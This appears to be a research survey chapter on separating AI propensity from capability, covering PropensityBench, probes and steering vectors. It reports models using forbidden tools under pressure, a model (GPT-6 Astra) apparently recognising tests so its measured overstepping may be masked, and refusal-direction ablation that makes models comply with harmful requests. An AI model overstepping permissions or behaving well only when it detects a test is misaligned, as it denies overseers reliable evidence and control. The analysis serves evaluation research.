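The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict a model's mistakes. They trained a statistical forecaster on 360 questions. For half of these, the accompanying text didn't contain the answer, so a model should have said it couldn't tell. They gave the forecaster ratings of each question on 18 kinds of cognitive demand and, in some runs, the question's window for ultracrepidarianism. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models that hadn't been pushed in either direction, adding the window raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689.

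On six existing tests not designed around a propensity, giving the forecaster windows for three propensities raised its score by 0.019 when it had to predict results on a test it hadn't seen, and by almost nothing when it had seen questions from the same test. These small gains are evidence about the questions more than the models, because the forecaster was given the windows but not each model's measured θ.

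The method depends on the windows being right. Romero and colleagues have since extended it to 28 propensities, using 8,376 questions that GPT-4o wrote to have particular windows. When GPT-5.1 judged the questions without seeing the intended windows, its own windows matched them exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both edges for 83.2%. An error of one level is considerable on a seven-level scale. The method can probably distinguish a strong bias from a weak one, but small differences between models may not mean much.

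### Choosing a forbidden tool

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate propensity from capability by supplying the capability through simulated tools. They built 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission). In each one, a model has a job to finish and two tools for doing it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system, so changing the call won't help. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

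The model then receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure of one of six kinds, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a threat to replace it. (The researchers label one kind "evaluation awareness", but it consists of hints that oversight is weakening, not signs of a test.) A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once. The researchers repeated the experiment with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, but kept its function and the warning about it the same.

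| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

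These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, but under pressure it is more than six times as likely to use the forbidden tool. A test with only one level of pressure would not have shown this change.

But a model under full pressure also gets more chances to misbehave, because a run with every message has thirteen rounds and a run without pressure has one. Suppose pressure made no difference and GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in every round. Its chance of using the tool at least once in thirteen rounds would be 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 47%, very close to the 46.1% in the table. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below its actual 77.8%, so extra chances are unlikely to explain its result. For o3 it gives 25%, well above the actual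 figure, presumably because some scenarios tempt o3 much more than others and the rounds aren't independent.

The calculation is therefore crude, but it shows the need for a comparison with thirteen rounds of neutral messages. Sehwag and colleagues report that more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. This is consistent with pressure causing the calls, but a polite reminder to finish the job might have had the same result.

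The tools also weren't quite equal in difficulty. To use the permitted tool, a model first had to collect information with other tools, while the forbidden one needed no information. A weak model might therefore choose the forbidden tool because it was simpler. The correlation between a model's score and its general ability was only about 0.10, which is some evidence against this explanation, but twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

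The effect of the name is harder to classify. Sehwag and colleagues take it as a sign that the models' safety training is shallow and responds to alarming words instead of consequences. They may be right, since the models, when asked, almost always agreed that the tool was off limits. But a harmless name could also make it harder for a model to notice, in the middle of a job, that the warning applies to this tool. In that case the new name made the task harder, and part of the increase reflects a lapse in skill.

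### Inclined to do what one cannot do

The models in PropensityBench mostly couldn't have carried out the forbidden actions without the simulated tools. A model can have a propensity to attempt something it can't do, but not to succeed at it, just as someone who can't sing may still volunteer at every karaoke night. If v is a successful cyberattack, its probability stays near zero for an unskilled model whatever the incentives, so the model has no propensity for v. If v is an attempted cyberattack, its probability may depend heavily on the incentives.

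A propensity without the matching capability is therefore a propensity to try. Voudouris and colleagues similarly write that incentives affect what a system is disposed to attempt. This matters when comparing two measurements, because a low rate of successful harm could reflect either a weak propensity to cause harm or a lack of capability. A system that tries to cause harm and fails may succeed once it becomes more capable.

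PropensityBench supplies the capability as a tool, which limits what we can infer. A single tool call is a much smaller commitment than a fifty-step attack, which would give a model many chances to stop. Further training that gave a model the real skill would also change its weights, and might change its propensities too. The results apply most directly to cases where someone connects an unmodified model to something dangerous.

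### A model that recognises the test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

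This looks like a large change in propensity, but the AI publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned the possibility of being in a test much more often in its written reasoning than Sol did. Astra also puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models do, so it may have noticed more tests than it mentioned. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded from its own tests that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its being aligned. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, raises the same doubt about a test in which OpenAI planted an extra "flag", or proof of success, in the software around some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish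 reliability in every setting and should be considered together with the findings on test recognition.

In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, π includes any sign that the model is being tested, and such a sign is an incentive like any other sign of oversight. If a model recognises every test, every measurement comes from a situation that contains such a sign. The evaluator has then learned p(v | π, θ) for those situations but nothing about situations without one, which are the ones that matter once people use the model.

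Suppose a model oversteps in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate is 10%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate drops to 1%, and the developer may announce a great improvement although the model would behave exactly as before in real use. But recognition alone could explain a fall from 48% to 0% only if Astra recognised nearly every run as a test and never overstepped when it did. Better training is at least as plausible an explanation for much of the fall, but we can't work out how much from the two percentages.

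We could say that the test masks this model's disposition to overstep, or, like Choi, we could count the absence of a test as part of the stimulus for that disposition. Either way, the evaluator has the same problem, because a test that the model recognises never creates the conditions in which the disposition would show.

Test recognition undermines measurements of capability less than measurements of propensity. A model that notices a test may hide a skill by failing on purpose, as in the example of the model that adds one to every sum. But noticing the test won't help it solve a problem that is beyond it, so success is still good evidence of capability, provided that the model hasn't memorised the answer. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of a good propensity, because a model with a bad one can usually still behave well, for example by leaving the forbidden tool alone.

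An evaluator can try to make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from records of real work. This gets more difficult as models improve, because recognising a test is itself a capability. An evaluator can also tell the model in some runs that it is in a test and in others that it isn't, and see whether its behaviour changes. A change shows that the cue matters, but if there is no change, the cue may just have failed to alter whether the model represents the situation as a test. Researchers have therefore begun to intervene on the model itself, using steering vectors to make it treat a test as real.

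## Whether directions that predict success encode ability

Researchers have found directions in models' activations that predict, before a model starts to answer, whether its answer will be right. Such a direction might encode the model's ability, but it might instead reflect how hard the question is, how familiar its subject is, or how readily the model commits to an answer.

### What encoding requires

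*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its inputs. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Chalmers presented information and use as rival principles, whereas Harding requires both.

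In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that BERT's activations represent parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

Each criterion has a test. For information, a probe has to identify nouns and verbs in sentences it wasn't trained on. For use, a researcher edits the activation so that no plausible probe can detect whether the word is a noun or a verb, and checks whether the model's judgements of grammar get worse. For misrepresentation, the researcher pushes the activation towards the correct value, "noun", and checks whether the output improves.

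Both edits must leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is hard because one activation carries information about many properties. An edit meant to erase whether a noun is singular might also erase information about the sentence's structure. The model would then choose the wrong verb form because it lost the structure, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the error to the noun's number.

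Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so misrepresenting must be something other than carrying false information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion from the test for having a representation at all. It seems worth keeping for ability, since a model that overestimates what it can do is misrepresenting its ability.

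### A lasting property and a passing event

A model keeps its abilities when it isn't running, but an activation occurs only during a particular run. So it seems that any direction could at most be evidence of an ability, part of how the model exercises it, or the model's own estimate of it.

The claim about capabilities is right for general abilities, which depend on the weights, but less clearly right for specific abilities, meaning what a model can do here and now. Suppose a user pastes a table of atomic weights into a conversation, and the model can now work out molecular weights that it couldn't before. The model's weights haven't changed. The new ability comes from the activations it computed from the table, which remain available for the rest of the conversation. A specific ability can therefore depend partly on activations.

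The claim about activations is true of each activation but not of a direction, which is the same on every run. Harding also argues that a single activation carries no information. A thermometer reading of 20 is uninformative unless we know what the thermometer would show at other temperatures. The whole pattern of activations across many inputs carries the information, and because the weights fix that pattern, it lasts as long as they do.

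An activation on one run isn't an ability, but it could still represent one. Someone who thinks "I can swim" is having a brief thought about a lasting ability. Similarly, saying that a direction *encodes* an ability doesn't require claiming that the direction is the ability.

Its three remaining possibilities are still useful, because they predict different results when a researcher intervenes. If a car has plenty of petrol, a receipt from the filling station is evidence that it can go another hundred miles, the petrol flowing to the engine is part of its doing so, and the fuel gauge gives an estimate of how far it can go. Tearing up the receipt doesn't affect the car, while blocking the fuel line stops it. Moving the needle on the gauge doesn't change how far the car can go, but it may persuade the driver to stop.

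### Predicting success from the question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for an "in-advance correctness direction" in six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They recorded each model's activation at the last token of a question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. They computed it from general trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects.

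They scored the direction as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues scored their forecaster, by how often it ranks a success above a failure. This measure is usually called AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Suppose two successes score 5 and 2 and two failures score 3 and 1. The success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

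For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI system, without using the model's activations. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Questions | Direction from trivia | Classifier using the text |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
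| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier does slightly better on trivia for five of the six models, but it loses much of its accuracy when the subject changes. The direction transfers well to questions about cities and people and to simple sums, less well to questions about medals, and hardly at all to word problems. This is good evidence that the direction tracks something more general than the quirks of one set of trivia questions.

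The failure on word problems doesn't mean that the activations contain no sign of success there. A direction trained on the word problems themselves predicted them reasonably well, so the relevant information seems to lie along a different line. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found something similar when they showed small models a question together with a candidate answer. They computed separate directions for correct answers about science, about school biology, and on a test of common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, every pair of directions had a cosine smaller than 0.15 in size. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

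In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular, so a low cosine mostly means that two directions have little in common. This is evidence against a single direction for "can", but not against encoded abilities, since knowing biology and resisting misconceptions are different abilities.

Individual cases suggest that the trivia direction might track how famous a person is. For Mistral 7B, one of the six models, the highest-scoring birth-year questions included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which the model answered correctly. A question about A. A. Milne also scored very high, but the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. A question about the actor Jim Carter scored very low, but the model answered it correctly. Ranking the questions by each person's fame would probably give much the same order.

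### More reasoning and a weaker prediction

If a direction encoded ability, we might expect it to track the ability as it improves. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. At each setting, they took the most common of five answers to each maths problem and trained probes on activations from before the model began to reason.

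| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model improved. A plausible reason is that the probe reads an activation from the end of the question, before a long chain of reasoning in which the model has many chances to make or find a mistake. The non-linear probe, a small neural network, recovered most of the lost accuracy at high effort, so some of the information may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

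The fall may also be partly noise. The AUROC is an average over three sets of problems, and one of them, from a 2025 mathematics competition, has only 30. At high effort the model got 28 of these right, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked the two failures.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared two kinds of difficulty on the same competition problems. They based human difficulty on the results of secondary-school students, and model difficulty on how often the model succeeded over repeated attempts. They scored linear probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort.

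The activations therefore encode which problems are hard for students more clearly than which are hard for the model. Some of this gap comes from the labels, because a success rate based on five attempts can take only six values. But the figure for the smaller models, which made fifty attempts at each problem, was still only 0.64.

GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that students find hard, including ones it could solve reliably. It seems to use information about human difficulty to adjust how long it reasons, although the correlation doesn't establish this.

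### One activation with two labels

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels draw, and "success" can mean several things. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10% of samples. If a researcher samples one answer, the question will probably get the label "fails". If the researcher samples fifty and counts any success, the chance of the label "succeeds" is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The model computes its activation before it makes any random choice, so all fifty attempts start from the same activation. It can go into the "fails" group in one experiment and the "succeeds" group in another.

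The number of attempts used to label each question can change the direction that a researcher finds. Suppose a model gets three questions right 0%, 10% and 95% of the time. Labels from single attempts will usually group the 10% question with the 0% question. If a question instead counts as solved when any of fifty attempts succeeds, the labels will almost always group the 10% question with the 95% question. The difference between the group means may then point a different way, even though the model hasn't changed.

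Majority voting draws yet another line between what a model can and can't do. Suppose 10% of a model's samples contain the right answer. If the other 90% all contain the same wrong answer, the right one will almost never win. If they contain dozens of different wrong answers, none of which appears in more than 5% of samples, the right answer will win given enough votes.

None of these labels is correct for every purpose, because how often a model must succeed to count as capable depends on the task. Predicting the success rate itself avoids choosing a threshold, but Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did worst at it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token, so each question got a single answer. They acknowledge that this ignores the randomness of normal use.

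Their labels also combine inability with reluctance. Some of the models answered "I don't know" to some questions, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong. These questions lay towards the low end of the direction, below those the models attempted and got wrong. The researchers suggest that the direction also tracks confidence. That may well be true, but a direction trained to count these answers as failures would probably score the questions low anyway.

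The problem would be much worse with the model trained to decline chemistry questions. Every refusal would count as a failure, so a probe trained on those labels would predict failure on questions that the model could answer. The probe would predict right answers well while measuring ability poorly. Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs that aren't attempts applies to training a probe as much as to scoring a test.

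### What a question demands

Even with perfect labels, a probe can predict success from activations that contain nothing about the model's ability. Suppose a model can add numbers of up to eight digits and no more, and one direction in its activations records the number of digits, d. A probe trained on its successes and failures might learn the score

8.5 − d,

which is positive exactly when the model will succeed. The probe is never wrong. But the only part of the formula that describes the model's ability is the 8.5, and that number belongs to the researcher's probe. The activations contain only d, which is a demand of the task and would be the same for any model.

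Training the model further would reveal the difference. If the model learned to add twelve-digit numbers but its activations still encoded only d, the old probe would keep predicting failure at nine digits. If the activations also encoded an up-to-date estimate of the model's own limit, a probe that read this estimate could adjust its predictions.

Probes can read a request's demands from a model's representations. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to identify three things about a user's request: whether it needs information from an outside source, whether it needs a transformation, such as a calculation, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. The probes got all three right for between 92.5% and 94.8% of 920 test requests, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that used only the text.

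These properties, which the researchers call "capability requirements", describe what a request needs rather than what the model can do. For example, a request to add a tip to a dinner bill and enter the total in an expense report needs a calculation and a change to a file, whether or not the model can do either.

The probes were also sensitive to wording. In one test request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the model is asked how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look something up, but the request already contains the answer. On 220 misleading requests like this, the probes got all three properties right only 58% to 62% of the time, though the text classifiers did much worse, at 36% to 39%. Choo and colleagues state that they don't test whether a model uses this information when it chooses a tool.

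One way to separate demand from ability is to compare a model's activations with another model's. If Llama's activations predict whether Qwen will answer correctly, they can't do so by recording Qwen's internal state, because Llama has no access to it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) made this comparison with three models of similar size. On complete sets of questions, probes that used another model's activations generally did about as well as probes that used the model's own.

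This could still hide some self-knowledge, because the models tended to succeed on the same questions. Any two models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama will succeed is also a fairly good sign that Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed.

On factual questions, the model's own activations had a small advantage. In a version of the experiment that added a fourth, larger model, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three factual sets and less consistent on the third. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a fact from memory. Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage in mathematics.

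Using only questions where Llama and Qwen differ handicaps the probe that reads the other model's activations. On these questions one model succeeds and the other fails, so any sign in Llama's activations that Llama will succeed would mislead a probe predicting Qwen's success. The measured advantage of a model's own activations may therefore overstate how much they add in ordinary use. It still suggests that activations contain information specific to the model that produced them, at least for factual questions. However, the probes seem to detect mostly how hard or familiar a question is for models in general.

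Lugoloobi and colleagues take a more favourable view because their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty did. But a question can be hard for most models and easy for most people, so this result doesn't show that the probes use information specific to GPT-OSS-20B.

### Moving the needle

Harding's criterion of use requires an intervention. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong trivia answers in seven models of up to about 7 billion weights. They then steered each model along the resulting direction at six strengths, intervening at one layer just before the answer began, and corrected none of the wrong answers.

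Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that steering at one point was too crude. Their probes were also fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. But we should expect the same result if the direction is the model's estimate of whether it has learned the answer. Making the model more confident wouldn't supply a fact it never learned, such as who won a medal.

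*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) describes a similar result. Sanyal and colleagues found a direction for a model's belief that a problem has a solution, but steering along it did not change the model's final answers.

An estimate of ability should also affect whether the model commits to an answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports evidence of this. The researchers found internal features associated with uncertainty and tripled their strength on 82 questions where a model had committed to a wrong answer. The model switched to "I don't know" on 30 of them.

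This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, because the boost moves an overconfident state towards the truth and the output improves. However, the researchers applied the boost only to questions they already knew the model had got wrong. Tripling the same features on questions the model had got right might have made it withhold many good answers, in which case the boost would just make the model more likely to decline.

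The same boost hardly affected the model when it gave its confidence as a number, and only one of 241 overconfident scores fell below the midpoint of 5. Information can thus affect one task and not another, which is why Harding defines use relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general. The restriction seems helpful for claims about ability, because answering a question and deciding whether to attempt it are different tasks.

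Steering has also produced one positive result. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found a direction for human difficulty and steered a small mathematics model towards "easier". Its accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose, but its answers also became shorter and included more computer code. On one problem, the unsteered model had repeated the same fragment of a word until it ran out of space, while the steered model wrote code and got the right answer. The steering may have helped mainly by stopping the model from getting stuck. That would affect how the model exercises its skill, but it wouldn't show that the model uses information about difficulty.

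### A double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether two mental functions are separate. If a patient can understand speech but can't produce it, production may be the harder task, and any brain damage might affect it first. If another patient can produce speech but can't understand it, difficulty alone can't explain both cases, which together are called a *double dissociation*.

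The method works on language models too. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) describes changing either the direction or the length of a model's activations. At one strength, changing the length lowered accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the direction. Changing the direction did far more damage to text prediction in general.

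Xiros and colleagues come closest to applying this design to something like "can" and "will". They gave seven models 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting some information. One set of probes predicted whether a problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable. The two sets used distinct directions, with cosines between 0.26 and 0.65. Hinting that a problem might be unsolvable mostly affected the second set. For Gemma 4, the strongest hint they report in detail changed only the second probe's prediction on 55% of the unsolvable problems, and only the first probe's on 8%.

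Part of this difference comes from how Xiros and colleagues trained the probes. They pooled activations from prompts with and without hints. Hints don't change whether a problem is solvable, so training rewarded the first probe for giving the same output with or without them. The second probe was trained on what the model wrote, which did change with the prompt, so training rewarded it for responding to the hints. Solvability is also a property of the problem rather than the model, which may be unable to solve a problem that has a solution.

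A better experiment would vary the model's ability while keeping the question the same. Suppose a researcher invents 400 people and gives each a profession and a birth year. Two copies of a model learn every profession, but one learns only the birth years of the first 200 people, and the other learns only those of the remaining 200. Both copies have seen every name in training and are asked the same birth-year questions, but each can answer only half of them. The researcher varies willingness by including in some prompts a request not to discuss people's ages.

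The researcher trains a "can" probe on prompts without the request, labeling each prompt with the success rate over many attempts. The researcher also trains a "will" probe to predict whether the copy will attempt an answer, using only questions the copy can answer so that the probe can't rely on differences in ability. On the same question, the "can" score should differ between the two copies but not change when the request is added. The "will" score should change with the request, even when the copy knows the answer.

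That would establish information. To test use, the researcher changes one direction at a time and measures how often the model attempts each group of questions. The researcher also makes the model answer, by writing the opening words "The year was" and letting it continue. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Change to the activations | Attempts, known years | Attempts, unknown years | Right on known years when made to answer |
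|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Push "will" towards declining | 50% | 6% | 90% |
| Remove "can", if it is an estimate | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Remove "can", if it is part of the exercise | 80% | 20% | 30% |

Pushing the "will" direction makes the model attempt fewer questions, but it still attempts more of those it can answer than those it can't, and it is just as accurate when forced to answer. If the "can" direction is an estimate of whether the model can answer, removing it makes the model attempt both kinds of question equally often, but the model still recalls the years as well as before. If the direction is part of how the model recalls the years, removing it lowers accuracy without changing attempts. Either result for "can", combined with the result for "will", would be a double dissociation.

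If removing the "can" direction changes nothing, the direction may have been only evidence of ability. But the same information might also lie along other directions, so the researcher would need to train new probes on the edited activations and confirm that they fail too, as Harding's test requires. If removing the "can" direction only made the model decline both known and unknown questions more often, the researcher would have found another direction for "will".

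## Whether directions for tendencies leave ability unchanged

Researchers have also found directions that change what a model tends to do, such as how readily it refuses. If tendency and ability are separate inside a model, moving its activations along one of these directions should change how often it does something without changing how well it can do it. We can check this by running an ordinary ability test with and without the shift in activations.

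### A plan and a standing tendency

A propensity covers many situations, but a plan concerns a single answer, so someone who usually turns down invitations may still plan to accept tonight's. In a language model, a plan exists only in the activations of one run.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for plans in models completing rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, a model might end the second with "night", about eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui trained probes on the activation at the line break, and the probes could often predict the rhyme, especially in larger models. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequencies.

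To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a run with a different rhyme. At the best layer, this made Google's Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break in those models too. Those two models still relied on the activation at the rhyming word itself.

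When the copying worked, Gemma still wrote a rhyme, but a different one. The copying changed its plan without changing its tendency to rhyme. Similarly, a probe that predicts a refusal from the end of a question may be detecting a plan to refuse that question. Such a plan is weak evidence of what the model would do under different incentives.

To describe a standing tendency, a researcher needs readings from many runs. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers took 912,000 responses in which models acted as the usual assistant or played other characters, and recorded where each fell along a direction associated with the assistant. They then set a minimum reading τ. For a unit vector v, the rule amounts to

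h' = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v.

If τ is 2 and an activation has a reading of 0.5, the rule adds 1.5v. If the reading is above 2, the rule adds nothing.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) tested how much a probe improves on predictions based on tendencies alone. The probes used an activation recorded before a model wrote a recipe to predict which of five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. But a predictor that used only how often the model omitted each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, partly because the model left out heavy cream in 94% of recipes. The probe's information about the particular recipe therefore added only 6.4 percentage points of accuracy.

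Nearly all of this gain came from soy sauce and sugar, so the probe may have detected the type of dish. A model will leave soy sauce out of most cake recipes even if it has no general tendency to avoid it.

Agarwal also asked the model which ingredients it would use itself, and its answers predicted the recipe 87.8% of the time, more often than the probe did. The comparison is unfair because listing the ingredients is already a large part of writing a recipe, while the probe used only a single activation.

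Agarwal also fine-tuned a small Llama model to avoid all five ingredients, which raised the share of ingredient lists without any of them from 4% to about 90%. To test the model's knowledge, Agarwal asked it what a professional chef would use in a traditional version of the dish. Before fine-tuning, 93% of its answers included at least one of the five ingredients. This fell to 36% after training on examples and to 14% after training with a reward. This knowledge may have remained in the model, since the reward penalised naming these ingredients in any context.

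(The probe results probably don't concern this trained habit. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in the probe experiment, which can't be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time.)

### Removing the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in chat models. Ablating it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

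We can work out when ablation should affect something else that the model is computing. Suppose r is a unit vector for refusal and a is a unit vector that the model uses to do chemistry. Ablating r changes the reading along a to

h'·a = h·a − (h·r)(r·a).

If the two directions are perpendicular, r·a is 0 and the chemistry reading stays the same. If r·a is 0.3 and the activation has a reading of 4 along r, the chemistry reading falls by 1.2. (This is only the immediate effect, since later layers may combine the two readings.)

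In chat models, ablating the refusal direction had little effect on scores in ability tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes the same experiment on models that write out long reasoning before answering. Ablation prevented refusals less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a score of 80% would fall to between 76% and 56%.

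The researchers conclude that refusal is harder to separate from ability in reasoning models. But ablation may slightly damage both chat and reasoning models, with the damage becoming noticeable only in long answers. If ablation added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake to each step of reasoning, it would spoil about 1% of ten-step answers and 18% of 200-step answers. In that case, chat models would have done well partly because their tests were short.

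Later work has also found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for judging that a request is harmful and another for refusing it, so a model that someone has tricked into complying may still represent the request as harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two sets of features in a Gemma model that produce different styles of refusal. Boosting one set led to safety warnings, and boosting the other led to more general deflections. These findings separate a judgement from a tendency, or one tendency from another, but none separates a tendency from an ability.

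In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer by comparing "I don't know" with "I won't". They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. Each set had one unanswerable question, such as one about a person who doesn't exist, one question that was inappropriate to answer, and an acceptable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed a difference-of-means direction between the refused questions and their acceptable versions.

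In six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the "won't" and "don't know" directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained to recognise "won't" questions also recognised 80% to 86% of "don't know" cases correctly. A probe trained on "don't know" cases recognised only 58% to 63% of "won't" questions correctly, not much better than chance.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. This sounds like further evidence of overlap, but it follows from the cosine c, because the component is always

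√((1 + c)/2).

Even two perpendicular directions would each have a component of 0.71 along that line.

The overlap suggests that ablating a "won't" direction could also make a model attempt questions it can't answer. But it doesn't show whether that direction overlaps with anything the model uses to answer questions correctly, because both directions concern declining, and no model could answer a question about a person who doesn't exist.

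### Changing a model's persona

A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Researchers introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it. Researchers start with a written description of the trait and use contrasting prompts to produce one set of responses with the trait and one without. They then compute the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, and keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

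This procedure fails for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sometimes recovered a missing direction by taking it from a fine-tuned version of the same model. Failing to find a persona vector is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for the trait.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how raising or lowering the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology affects a model's ability. They used a related method, which boosts or suppresses selected numbers inside each layer, and compared four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on six tests.

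All ten persona settings raised average scores for following instructions, by 11 to 15 points. They all also lowered average scores on a collection of difficult reasoning problems, with the largest drop, 39.5 points, for low extraversion.

Whether the traits caused these effects is less clear. The interventions for high and low extraversion both improved instruction following and hurt reasoning, so some of the effect must come from what they have in common. The trait probably matters too, because scores for high and low openness differed by about 12 points on average. In a model with 14 billion weights, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were close to noise.

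A model with low extraversion may also score lower because it writes fewer steps of working, even if it is no less able to solve the problems. Comparing only answers with the same amount of working would help show whether this had happened.

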